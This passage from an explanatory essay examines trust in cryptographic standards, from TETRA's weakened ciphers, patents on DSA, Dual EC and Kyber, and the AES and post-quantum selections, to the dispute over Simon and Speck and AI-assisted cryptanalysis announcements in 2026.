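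ETSI rejected the word "backdoor". In a joint statement with an industry association, reported in Critical Comms' *ETSI and TCCA*, ETSI said it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies and that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. Wouter Bokslag told Dark Reading that weakening a cipher on purpose without telling the public fits the usual definition of a backdoor. Bokslag's argument is stronger. Export rules may explain why ETSI weakened TEA1, but ETSI did not tell buyers that 48 of the key's 80 bits added no security.

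Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, gave the fullest account from ETSI's side to the journalist Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that SAGE, which included government members, had designed the ciphers, and that the TETRA group learned of the shortened key only when it received them. Manufacturers also knew, and an ETSI spokeswoman said they could have advised their customers. But many customers had no better option, because export authorities had refused to let some European companies sell TEA3 abroad and those companies had to supply TEA1 instead.

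Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. This is hard to accept, because a search through 32 bits would have taken a twentieth of a second at the speed of the EFF's 1998 DES machine. If ETSI had published the key length of 32 bits, anyone could have worked this out, as critics of DES did with a similar calculation in the 1970s.

Murgatroyd made a better point in saying that the other flaws lay in TETRA's published protocol, not in its secret ciphers. This is true of the most serious one, in which an attacker imitates a base station and resets a radio's clock so that the radio reuses old keystream. Anyone could have spotted it in the public documents, and Meijer and colleagues suspect that nobody did because the secrecy around TETRA put researchers off. But the team also found two flaws, in how radios hide their identities and agree on keys, that only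 people with the secret algorithms could see.

TEA3 shows how little a private assurance is worth to outsiders. Its S-box gives the same output for two different inputs, which is very unusual. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who said that this did not weaken the cipher, and Zetter replied that of course they would say so. Gregor Leander, a Bochum cryptographer who had worked on GEA-1 and had no government role, then examined the S-box and reached much the same verdict. He thought it was badly made but probably not exploitable. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) later reported another oddity in the cipher, that the 80-bit register holding the key splits into a chain of two 40-bit ones.

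### Publication and the findings of 2025

When Zetter interviewed Murgatroyd, ETSI had introduced three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and was keeping them secret on the "strong recommendation" of governments. Murgatroyd conceded that ETSI could publish them if it wanted to. That November, ETSI (2023) announced that its TETRA committee had met, with governments also attending, and agreed unanimously to publish all the ciphers. A spokesperson told Land Mobile, in *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms*, that secrecy had been common in the early 1990s but that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is widely used. ETSI released the original ciphers and the newer ones in July 2024.

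Publication exposed more weakened ciphers. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* reports that TEA4 reduces its 80-bit key to 56 bits. The 2025 study of TEA3 describes TEA7 as obviously weakened too, so ETSI was still introducing weakened ciphers in 2022.

For users stuck with TEA1, ETSI (2023) had recommended adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that runs from one radio to the other. Meijer and colleagues had suggested the same, but warned that they could not vouch for products they had been unable to examine. They then extracted one from a radio made by Sepura, as Schneier recounts in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. It used AES with a 128-bit key, but one version cut the key to 56 bits. The following calculation assumes that the graphics card that broke TEA1 could test keys for the other ciphers at the same speed:

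| Cipher | Time to search the advertised key | Time to search the reduced key |
|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | 460 million years (80 bits) | 52 seconds (32 bits) |
| TEA4 | 460 million years (80 bits) | 28 years (56 bits) |
| Weakened end-to-end version | 10²³ years (128 bits) | 28 years (56 bits) |

A thousand such cards would bring 28 years down to about ten days, which is well within the means of a government.

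The researchers presented this and other flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025), the end-to-end system was also open to replay attacks, in which someone records a genuine message and resends it later. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* adds that the fix for the clock-resetting attack of 2023 was insufficient. It is unclear which organisations have the 56-bit version, and Midnight Blue advised everyone who uses end-to-end encryption on TETRA to check.

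## Patents and control over a standard

ETSI controlled the TETRA ciphers by keeping them secret, whereas a patent gives its owner control over a design that anyone can read. To get one, an inventor files a description of the invention, which the patent office publishes, and a list of claims, which define what the owner will control. Once the office grants the patent, the owner can charge others for using what the claims cover, set conditions on its use or refuse permission. In the early 1990s a US patent lasted 17 years.

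The NSA had classified the Clipper system's Skipjack cipher, and patents held by the cryptographer Silvio Micali may have covered its key escrow process. Anyone could read those patents, but using the process might have required Micali's permission. In July 1994, NIST announced an agreement in principle to license the patents (NIST, 1994).

ANSI and ISO charge for copies of their standards, and Bernstein and colleagues consider the prices high enough to interfere with public evaluation. Someone who has bought a copy can use the method it describes without paying again, unless the method is patented.

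| Restriction | Who can read the design | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret specification | People the owner approves | People the owner approves |
| Text for sale | Anyone who buys a copy | Anyone, if no patent applies |
| Patent | Anyone | Anyone with the owner's permission, until the patent expires |

### Does ownership make a standard less trustworthy?

The argument that it does runs as follows:

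1. The owner of a patent on a standard decides who may use it and on what terms.
2. The owner gains from wide use, and so has a reason to promote the standard and play down its faults.
3. The owner can stop people from using altered versions, including safer ones.
4. So a patented standard deserves less trust than a free one.

The first premise is true of any patent, but it concerns price and access. A cipher can be expensive and sound.

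The second premise depends on who owns the patent. A private firm that earns royalties has an obvious reason to promote its own method. It also loses those royalties if somebody breaks the method, so it has a reason to make the method strong, though not to publicise a fault that only it has found. A government that charges nothing has no royalties to protect. A security agency that owns the patent still has a conflict of interest, but the conflict comes from its interception work and would exist without the patent.

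The third premise is the most relevant to security, because people who distrust part of a standard may want to change it. A patent owner who promises free use gives up licensing income but may keep the power to block such changes, depending on how the promise is worded.

### The Digital Signature Algorithm

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owned the patent on RSA, the signature method that industry already used in the 1980s, and licensed it exclusively to the inventors' company, RSA Data Security. NIST said it chose the NSA's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) over RSA partly because it wanted a royalty-free standard. This account comes from *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard* (1994), an appendix to a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

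Avoiding royalties was a legitimate reason for NIST to choose the NSA's algorithm over RSA, but probably not the main one. NIST had invited proposals for public-key algorithms in 1982, and RSA Data Security was willing to negotiate. According to congressional investigators, NIST dropped the project at the NSA's request. When the two agencies returned to the subject in 1989, NIST's experts argued for RSA because it could encrypt as well as sign, which the NSA's algorithm could not. NSA officials objected that the released memos left out higher-level discussions in which NIST's management had agreed with them. Even so, because RSA was patented, NIST could publicly defend the NSA's choice on grounds unrelated to interception.

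David Kravitz applied for a patent on the DSA in July 1991 and assigned it to the US government, because the NSA had funded the work. A month later NIST proposed the algorithm as a standard, promised to make it available worldwide without royalties, and said it thought no other patents applied.

Claus Schnorr, a mathematician in Frankfurt, disagreed. He had patented a signature method that the DSA closely resembled, and the government had no rights to the patent. Public Key Partners, a licensing partnership that included RSA Data Security, said its patents from Stanford and MIT also covered the DSA. It then acquired the rights to Schnorr's patent.

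In June 1993 NIST announced a settlement. It would give Public Key Partners an exclusive worldwide licence to the government's own patent, and the partnership would collect royalties from commercial users. Detweiler (1993), in *it's official*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, reproduced the notice. Personal, noncommercial and government use would be free. Otherwise the partnership would charge up to:

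- 2.5% of the price of hardware
- 5% of the price of software
- 1% of any part of the price above $1,000
- $1 a year, after three free years, for each certificate confirming a signature's authenticity that a commercial service issued

A software package costing $3,000 would therefore have carried a royalty of up to $70, and a service with a million certificates would have owed $1 million a year. The arrangement would have run until 2010, long after most of the partnership's own patents expired.

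One clause did affect security. The partnership offered a free licence for key management, the handling of encryption keys, to makers of chips that combined the DSA with the government's key escrow system. It made no such offer to companies that wanted the same technology without escrow. The terms would have given manufacturers a financial reason to choose the version that the police could tap, and Detweiler accused the partnership of selling out.

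Most of the protest was about money. Gilmore (1993) pointed out in *NIST tries to grant RSA Data Security an exclusive patent for DSS* that IBM and the government had given the DES patent to the public for free. The federal advisory board on computer security complained that NIST had abandoned its original goal. After a majority of potential users objected, the Clinton administration decided that digital signatures would spread only if the method was free, and NIST reopened the talks in early 1994.

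NIST approved the standard that May without a settlement. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard* (1994) says that anyone may use the government's patent without payment or written permission. It also says that NIST reviewed the rival patents and concluded that the standard infringed none of them. This legal opinion was not a guarantee, and in June a director of Public Key Partners was still calling a lawsuit a pending question. NIST planned for the government to accept liability for any infringement in its own pilot project, but other users had no such protection.

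The protest succeeded partly because companies could calculate what they would pay from the proposed royalties. Outsiders had no comparable way to test the rumour that the DSA had a backdoor. People suspected one because the NSA had designed the algorithm, and making the patent free to use neither confirmed nor removed that suspicion. The NSA also patented SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256, and the government's royalty-free licence likewise doesn't show whether those functions have a backdoor.

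### Certicom and elliptic curves

Certicom, a Canadian company, accumulated many patents on elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2003 the NSA licensed 26 of them for $25 million, according to Koblitz and Menezes. Two years later the agency announced Suite B, a list of recommended algorithms for government communications up to Top Secret. At first, all of Suite B's public-key methods used elliptic curves.

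The NSA's approval of elliptic curves for protecting American secrets is better evidence that it trusted them than the $25 million it paid. A payment alone is weak evidence, since the agency also reportedly paid RSA Security $10 million in the deal that made Dual EC a default. Even the approval doesn't rule out a "nobody but us" weakness, meaning one the agency believed only it could exploit.

Patents affected which methods people used. Suite B originally included ECMQV, a way for two parties to agree on a key, but the NSA dropped it in 2008, and Koblitz and Menezes presume that patents were the reason. In 2010 the agency allowed RSA back for information up to Secret because companies and government departments were moving to elliptic curves so slowly. Worry about patents plausibly contributed to the delay.

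A private patent can also change hands, so a user cannot rely on the original owner's restraint. BlackBerry bought Certicom, and the Irish company Malikie Innovations later acquired cryptography patents from BlackBerry. In May 2025, Malikie sued the data-centre company Core Scientific, alleging that its Bitcoin mining infringed such patents (Bloomberg Law, *Data Center Operator Hit With Patent Suit Over Bitcoin Mining*, 2025). The case was still going in June 2026, when an appeals court refused to move it to another district (Weld, *Fed. Circ. Declines WDTX Transfer Bid In Crypto Patent Case*, 2026).

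### The patents on the Dual EC backdoor

Some of Certicom's patents concern Dual EC, a random number generator. Anyone who knows the number connecting its points P and Q can predict its output. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom described this weakness in a provisional application, which secures an early filing date for a later patent. They sought rights over both using the weakness as a backdoor and avoiding it.

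| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2005 | Certicom files the provisional application |
| March or April 2005 | The US patent office refers it to the Defense Department |
| 23 January 2006 | Certicom files the full application |
| 2 February 2006 | An NSA reviewer recommends against keeping the provisional application secret |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes Dual EC as a standard |
| 27 July 2006 | The World Intellectual Property Organization publishes the full application |
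| 21 August 2007 | Shumow and Ferguson present the same attack at the Crypto conference |
| 4 July 2012 | Certicom receives a European patent |
| 12 March 2013 | Certicom receives its first US patent on the subject |
| 28 December 2013 | Tanja Lange draws wide attention to the application in a talk |

The application calls the secret number an escrow key and explains how an administrator could use it to recover the session keys of recorded TLS connections. Researchers carried out essentially the same attack in 2014. The inventors suggested using the escrow key to recover data after someone lost a key, or to let "trusted law enforcement agents" read the traffic of criminals.

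The application also gives several ways to close the backdoor, including dropping more of each coordinate. Another is to generate Q with a hash function, which the NSA had told Don Johnson not to discuss publicly. The inventors also suggested passing the output through a one-way function, or choosing a Q that visibly contains something hard to produce by multiplication, such as a name.

In March 2010 the US patent office decided that Certicom had put two inventions into one application and told it to choose one. Certicom kept the claims on avoiding the Dual EC backdoor and left out those on using it. When the patent became widely known in 2013, some people wondered whether somebody had suppressed the missing claims. The patent office's files, which *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* examines in detail, show that this was a routine split. Certicom could have pursued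 the other claims separately, and its European patent covers both using and avoiding the backdoor.

The patents on avoiding the backdoor are more troubling than a patent on using it, which is unlikely to stop a spy. The first claim of a later Certicom patent in the US, *Elliptic curve random number generation*, covers running the generator with two points when neither is a known multiple of the other. Read literally, that describes Dual EC with honestly chosen points, so Certicom could have charged people for using the standard safely, or refused to let them. In practice this hardly mattered, because most cryptographers had given up on Dual EC years before Certicom received any of these patents.

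### Why publication in 2006 warned so few people

A clear account of the backdoor was public 13 months before Shumow and Ferguson's talk, but hardly anyone read it. Certicom never publicised it, and the title of the published patents, "Elliptic Curve Random Number Generation", didn't mention a backdoor. The provisional application's title had begun with the words "Verifiably Trapdoor-Free".

In a 2014 email quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, Brown said the patent was part of an effort to make the possibility of a backdoor publicly known, "at first quietly". Brown had also mentioned the possibility in a March 2006 research paper, and had expected publicity to make the standards bodies withdraw the default points. Brown and Vanstone took part in the ANSI committee's discussions, but do not appear to have told the committee about the attack. In a later mailing-list debate, *Dual EC backdoor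 was patented by Certicom?*, one participant argued that a company involved in internet security had a duty to denounce such a flaw.

Brown's account may well be sincere, since a company that wanted to hide the backdoor would not have filed a detailed description of it. But patenting was a poor way to warn people, because patents on Dual EC would be worth money only if people used it, which gave Certicom a financial reason not to campaign for its withdrawal. This fits the second premise of the argument against ownership, although here, unusually, the owner had not designed the standard.

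### Secrecy orders on inventions

The US government can keep a patent application secret, even one from a private inventor, which makes the invention hard for outsiders to examine. The patent office screens new applications and refers those that might affect national security to the relevant agencies. If a defence agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, it recommends a secrecy order. The Commissioner for Patents then issues the order and withholds publication, or the patent itself, for as long as the national interest requires.

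Certicom's applications went through this process three times, and each time the NSA recommended against an order. The first review took most of a year and ended, probably by coincidence, one day after NIST's deadline for comments on its draft standard. The second lasted from March 2006 to April 2007. By then the application had been public for nine months, so an order would have been pointless. The third, in 2013, took only a few days.

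The first review shows that the NSA had a description of the backdoor by February 2006, when the agency made its own recommendation, four months before NIST published the standard. The patent office had sent its letter to the Defense Department in the spring of 2005, but the papers do not show who read it then, so February 2006 is the firmest date for what the NSA knew.

The lack of an order is only weak evidence in the NSA's favour. An agency with a backdoor to protect might have wanted to suppress the description, but an order would have confirmed to two expert cryptographers that they had found something important. It also could not have stopped Niels Ferguson's separate report to ANSI. The official who reviewed the application may also have known nothing about the agency's plans for Dual EC.

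### Kyber and the limits of free use

NIST had to deal with patents again when it chose Kyber, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Jintai Ding had patents that might cover it, and so did the French research centre CNRS, together with the University of Limoges.

The patents probably delayed the announcement. An internal NIST draft of 2 March 2022 already named Kyber as the choice, according to *Patent timeline*, a page on Daniel Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to. In April NIST said the delay was due to legal steps rather than technical doubts. It announced the choice in July and published excerpts from the two licences in November.

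Not everyone thought NIST needed both licences. Lyubashevsky and Stehlé, two of Kyber's designers, argued that CNRS's claim was wrong and that CNRS had contradicted it in an earlier patent dispute. Buying a licence may still have been sensible, because many companies would avoid a standard that might get them sued, even if they expected to win.

The licences let anyone use Kyber as NIST published it without paying or asking, and CNRS confirms that users need no separate licence for its patents. But both owners kept the right to enforce their patents against other uses. Ding's terms are the stricter of the two in the excerpts that NIST published. They exclude any "modification, extension, or derivation" of the parameters, the numbers that set Kyber's size and strength. They cover other bodies' standards only if the parameters are identical to NIST's. The CNRS licence has no such limits on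 parameters and covers other bodies' standards based on the algorithm.

If a foreign standards body distrusted NIST's parameters and specified larger ones, its users would lose the protection of Ding's licence and would have to find out whether the patent covers their version. The Kyber licence terms therefore make it riskier to act on a doubt about the standard. Dual EC's users faced a similar risk, since they could lose their certification if they replaced the NSA's points. There is no sign that anybody designed the Kyber terms to discourage scrutiny, and identical parameters help products work together.

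The licences also cover only the patents of the owners who signed them. In May 2022 another cryptographer, Yunlei Zhao, said that patents held by Zhao's team covered Kyber, though the team wanted credit, not money. Bernstein writes on his site, cr.yp.to, that the available documents do not show whether NIST evaluated this claim or why NIST has not published the full licences. He co-designed a competing candidate, so he is not neutral, but anyone relying on a licence has good reason to ask for the full text. In *Complaint regarding BCP 79 violations* (2025), he told the Internet Architecture Board that two IETF drafts on Kyber broke the IETF's patent rules.

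Later patents could restrict how people use a standard even if the standard itself stays free. *Patent-buyout updates*, a mailing-list post, points out that someone can patent a faster way of running a published algorithm, or a defence against attackers who measure a device's power use or timing. A version with such a defence might then not be free to use, even though the basic version would be.

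### Cost, adoption and belief

In these cases, patents have mainly affected the cost and adoption of standards. They nearly led to a royalty on the DSA, probably contributed to ECMQV's removal from Suite B, and delayed Kyber. People who doubted the soundness of these standards usually cited the NSA's involvement, not patent ownership. After the 2013 revelations, critics questioned elliptic curves because the NSA had promoted them, but Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of the curves.

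Patents have influenced beliefs about soundness mostly through commercial rivalry. In the mid-1990s RSA's website quoted well-known cryptographers who called elliptic curves untested and based on esoteric mathematics. RSA's supporters made the same case at an ANSI committee meeting in December 1995, and Koblitz and Menezes recall that it impressed the industry representatives who had little technical background. The NSA's representative left the room to make a phone call, then returned and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for communications among all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. The committee approved the standards. Its nontechnical members had heard from supporters of a rival patented method and from an agency that both makes and breaks codes, and they could not check either side's mathematics.

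## Open competitions and the standing of NIST after 2013

The ANSI committee approved elliptic curves largely on the NSA's word. Two years later, NIST began choosing standards through open competitions, which rely much less on anyone's word. Anyone may submit a design or publish attacks on the submissions before the organiser picks a winner.

### How NIST chose AES

NIST's first open competition was to choose a replacement for DES. In 1997 NIST asked for comments on draft criteria for the new cipher, and it settled the criteria only after a public workshop. Few academics attended its early meetings, so it held later ones alongside research conferences that cryptographers already went to, including one in Rome.

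Fifteen teams submitted full designs, and by Kostyuk and Landau's count, only one team was entirely American. NIST had said in advance that it would compare the designs on security, cost and practical qualities such as simplicity and how well they ran in both hardware and software.

Every team in the competition had a reason to attack its rivals' designs, and researchers who hadn't entered could build a reputation by breaking one. An attack written up by six cryptographers eliminated Magenta, a cipher from Deutsche Telekom, almost as soon as its designers had presented it. NIST measured how fast the candidates ran but left most of the codebreaking to outsiders. After each round, it published a report explaining its choices. It chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, from five finalists with no known security flaws, and renamed it AES.

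In 2007 NIST launched a similar competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, because the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and others had found attacks on older ones. A European design called Keccak won in 2012.

### What a competition cannot rule out

The argument for distrusting a security agency's standards had three premises: the agency gains from a weakness that only it can exploit, it can get such a weakness into a standard, and outsiders may not find it. An open competition does not change the agency's motive.

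An open competition makes it much harder for an agency to plant a weakness in a standard. The NSA submitted nothing to the AES competition, so it would have had to recruit or deceive one of the fifteen teams, and that team would have had to win. A planted weakness is also less likely to go unnoticed, because rival experts are searching for flaws and gain from publishing them.

But the agency could still influence the final choice. If five finalists looked sound and the NSA privately knew how to break one, it could steer NIST towards that design without planting a flaw, using true remarks about speed or the cost of hardware. Outsiders could not tell such advice from honest advice, even if they read it. This risk is limited because the agency would need to find a flaw that all the rival teams had missed. The NSA also later approved AES for classified data, which makes it less likely that it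 knew how to break the cipher.

Even the openness of the AES competition depended partly on the NSA. Brian Snow, technical director of the agency's defensive side, became co-chair of the NSA's joint working group with NIST in September 1997. Kostyuk and Landau consider his support critical to the open process.

A competition also tests only the design that the winners submitted. In August 2013 NIST planned to standardise Keccak with different settings that would make it faster. The change would have cut the work of finding an input for a given 512-bit output from 2⁵¹² steps to 2²⁵⁶. Even 2²⁵⁶ steps are far beyond any computer, and Keccak's designers supported the change. But the first reports about Dual EC appeared a few weeks later, and NIST returned to the original settings after protests.

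### Repairs after Dual EC

Before NIST approved Dual EC, the random number generator with a hidden key, it asked whether anyone had corrupted the generator and found no evidence. Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST never asked whether anyone could have corrupted it, and the answer to that question would have been yes.

In February 2014 NIST published a draft of the principles that would govern its future standards. Civil society groups asked it to explain publicly what the NSA contributed to each standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, asked whether NIST's staff were trained to spot attempts at subversion.

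That spring NIST also brought in outside reviewers, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel. They concluded that NIST could keep consulting the NSA but had to be able to assess and reject its advice. Preneel wanted NIST to say what it meant by words such as "consult" and "coordination". Rivest wanted all communication between the agencies about standards to be in writing and on the public record.

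Under the final principles, published in 2016, NIST accepts contributions to proposed standards only in writing, which leaves a record of who suggested a change. But monthly meetings between NIST and NSA staff continue, and both agencies normally review freedom of information requests about their joint work before NIST releases anything. Outsiders can therefore see more of what the NSA proposes than they could in 2006, but they still can't see everything it tells NIST.

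NIST's larger cryptography staff may matter more than its new rules. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC, and more than three times as many by 2019. It also hosts five or six guest researchers in cryptography a year, some of them sponsored by foreign governments. A larger team is less likely to need the NSA's help with the mathematics, as Kelsey needed it with Dual EC, and the foreign-sponsored guests would make it harder for NIST to do the NSA a favour unnoticed.

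### Restored trust or a lack of choice?

Kostyuk and Landau wanted to know why NIST had kept its position after such a failure. They studied official documents and public comments. They also interviewed NIST staff, academic cryptographers, industry engineers and a European official, mostly between 2018 and 2020. Some interviewees spoke anonymously.

This method is good for reconstructing what happened, but it does not measure how many cryptographers trust NIST. Several interviewees had worked for NIST or advised it. Landau had sat on a federal board that advised it, and had commented on the 2014 draft. Kostyuk and Landau also interviewed the best-known sceptics, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange. In 2014 Bernstein complained that NIST was issuing standards too fast for anyone to examine properly, and suspected that it still had a private channel to the NSA. Kostyuk and Landau regard Bernstein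 as largely an outlier.

They conclude that no credible alternative to NIST has emerged, for different reasons in different places:

- China and Russia have excellent cryptographers, but other countries fear that their standards would serve state surveillance.
- The European Union has both expertise and a good reputation, but its treaties leave national security to member states. Several senior European cryptographers said that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a joint effort.
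- Japan recommends ciphers for its own government, but few people outside the country use them.
- Companies can make a method popular, but rivals doubt that a company would choose fairly between its own design and theirs.

Kostyuk and Landau think NIST survived both because of its repairs and because it had no rival. The best evidence for restored trust is that cryptographers kept taking part. NIST received 82 submissions from 25 countries for its next big selection, of methods that resist quantum computers. But even cryptographers who distrust NIST may take part, because its choices are so widely adopted. A senior cryptographer from Asia told Kostyuk and Landau that if NIST chooses an algorithm, the whole world uses it.

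Cases in which users had an alternative to NIST's standards are more revealing. In 2015 an internet research group invited proposals for new elliptic curves. Google adopted Bernstein's Curve25519 without waiting for the result or consulting NIST. Microsoft's product teams followed, although Microsoft's own researchers had proposed something else. Curve25519 was also fast and came with working code, so distrust was not the only reason to prefer it. Still, some users switched from NIST's curves once they had a good replacement.

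The cryptographer from Asia also said that NIST's work is valuable because many experts around the world take part in it. That suggests a narrower trust in NIST than the agency might like. Cryptographers trust the competition because they and their rivals do the checking, and they need NIST mainly to run it and make the result official.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA took two of its own ciphers, Simon and Speck, to ISO without an open competition. It had published them in 2013 for devices with very little computing power, with Simon suited to hardware and Speck to software. *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs*, an NSA paper, called this look into the agency's design work "almost unprecedented". Both ciphers repeat a simple step many times, and each has ten versions with different block and key sizes. Anyone could study them, and nobody has published a practical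 attack on a full version of either.

In October 2014 an ISO working group began to consider the ciphers for its lightweight cryptography standard. The fullest public account of the meetings comes from two experts who took part, both highly critical of the NSA. They recall that NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers became the project's editors, responsible for dealing with objections to their own work. In the first national responses, the United States and Russia were in favour and Germany and Norway were against.

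*Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reports that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Debby Wallner, an NSA expert who had worked on standardising Dual EC, called it the elephant in the room but said that the agency had apologised and that it was time to move on.

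The delegates' main technical complaint was that the NSA had not explained its design, and for four years the agency published no explanation. Designers usually describe the attacks they tried and say why they chose each number, so that others can look for what they missed. Tech Monitor reports complaints that the NSA would not answer questions about parts of the procedure Simon uses to expand its key.

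That changed in June 2017 with Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2017), in *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK*. The designers said that the ciphers' security margins averaged about 30% and were always above 25%. A security margin is the share of a cipher's rounds that the best known attack cannot reach. Delegates tried to confirm these figures from other numbers in the paper. For the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, which has 68 rounds, their method gives:

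1. The best single pattern that an attacker could follow through the cipher covers 37 rounds.
2. Many patterns working together might extend this by 50%, to 55.5 rounds.
3. The attacker can add a round at each end, making 57.5.

That leaves 10.5 rounds, a margin of about 15%. The designers replied that 50% had been a very conservative upper limit and changed it to 25%. The same calculation then gives a margin of 29%, close to the original claim. But the designers had not shown how they reached either percentage, so delegates could not tell which was right.

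The NSA's editors told a meeting in Berlin that any native English speaker would have understood the paper, and they would not explain it further for the other people in the room. They also refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of any others.

The project needed the support of about two-thirds of the countries that voted for or against it. It got that only once:

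| Meeting that discussed the vote | For | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

After the second vote, the delegates decided there was still too much serious opposition to go ahead. The NSA had already dropped the versions with smaller blocks. At a meeting of 16 countries in Wuhan in April 2018, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue, and four abstained.

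Neal Ziring, an NSA technical director, told Tech Monitor that the ciphers were good and had solid security, and that the agency had analysed them for several years and academics had done so since 2014. When Reuters asked NSA officials whether the agency could break the ciphers, they said only that they firmly believed the ciphers were secure. The officials wanted ISO's approval because it would encourage companies that sell to the US government to use them.

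Ziring had a point, since years of failed public attacks are evidence of a cipher's strength, but that evidence is weaker when the security margin is thin and the designer may know better attacks than anyone else. ISO also had less need for the proposed ciphers because its standard already contained two lightweight ones, from Orange and Sony. The working group said it was not judging the proposed ciphers' security or quality. The members who opposed them had not been given enough reason to accept them.

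The ciphers did get into other ISO standards. The NSA reported in *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* that ISO had approved both in November 2018 for radio tags, the small chips that track goods. A different committee, which deals with identification technology, handled that work. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard for another term in April 2024.

### The post-quantum selection

In 2015 the NSA advised organisations that hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves to save their money for methods that could resist quantum computers. Kostyuk and Landau say it was unclear whether quantum computing or weaknesses in existing cryptography had prompted this advice.

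NIST then began to select cryptographic methods meant to resist quantum computers. It avoided calling the process a competition because its own rules required a competition to have one winner, and it wanted to standardise several designs. Researchers again published attacks, some of them late in the process. In July 2022 NIST kept the design SIKE for further study. Within weeks, two Belgian researchers had broken it with about an hour of computation on an ordinary processor.

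NIST chose Kyber as its main method for agreeing on keys and published it in 2024 as ML-KEM. Bernstein, who had co-designed a rival candidate, objected to both the process and the mathematics. In 2022 he sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA, arguing that the public could not see how much influence the NSA had. NIST said that it had consulted the NSA but made its own decisions and published its reasons.

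Bernstein's mathematical objection concerned Kyber-512, the smallest version. An attack on it requires both calculation and fetching data from a huge memory. Bernstein said that NIST had multiplied two amounts of work that it should have added. If, for example, each step of an attack takes 1,000 units of calculation and a million units of memory access, the step takes 1,001,000 units in total. Multiplying would give a billion and make the attack look about a thousand times harder than it is. Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, disagreed with this analysis and said experts could differ on how hard such attacks were. He maintained that Kyber-512 was at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, but NIST recommended the next size up for general use.

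Other cryptographers could work through this dispute themselves because it was about published numbers, but they could judge the private advice at issue in the lawsuit only from the records NIST released.

IETF participants argued over whether to use ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid scheme. In a hybrid, the two ends of a connection agree on one key with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then hash the two together. An attacker has to recover both keys. Supporters of hybrids point out that they protect users if someone breaks ML-KEM, as happened to SIKE, and add little overhead to a connection. Opponents reply that using two methods means more code, more chances for mistakes and another migration later, when the elliptic curve no longer helps.

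In 2025 the IETF's TLS working group took up a draft for using ML-KEM alone. Bernstein objected that this removed a safeguard that added little overhead, and he disputed that the group had reached consensus. The French and German cybersecurity agencies also recommend hybrids. The NSA specifies the largest version of ML-KEM for national security systems and says it has enough confidence in the algorithm not to require hybrids there.

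The NSA's use of ML-KEM, like its use of AES, offers little reassurance that the algorithm has no weakness only the NSA can exploit. People who suspect such a weakness can protect themselves without having to prove it exists by using a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve key exchange, provided the elliptic-curve exchange remains secure.

### The announcements of December 2026

By 2026 people were also using AI models to attack these standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real one. The blog Cryptography Engineering explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weakened HAWK and seeing whether it recovers keys and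 forges signatures. It is harder to check a claim to have sped up an attack that is still impossible to run. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's matching standard for signatures. The company said the attack was not practical, but that it had become somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers examined the work and agreed that it was far from practical, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. One of them, Christopher Peikert, said it did not improve on existing attacks against the NIST standards themselves. Another, Vadim Lyubashevsky, has a stake in the answer because he helped design Kyber, but readers could also consult the published work and the other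 reviewers.

Two days later, the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presents this as a response to Anthropic's published attack, but that was not the main reason. The attack concerned the same standards that the NSA wanted adopted faster, so it would be an odd reason to hurry.

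On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. According to the version published by OpenAI, the government's announcement had referred to these discoveries. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and they are unrelated to Anthropic's paper of 30 November. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

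The NSA had also tried to limit further research. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the agency asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small teams working closely with the agency continue. The companies seem to have continued in some form, since they argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

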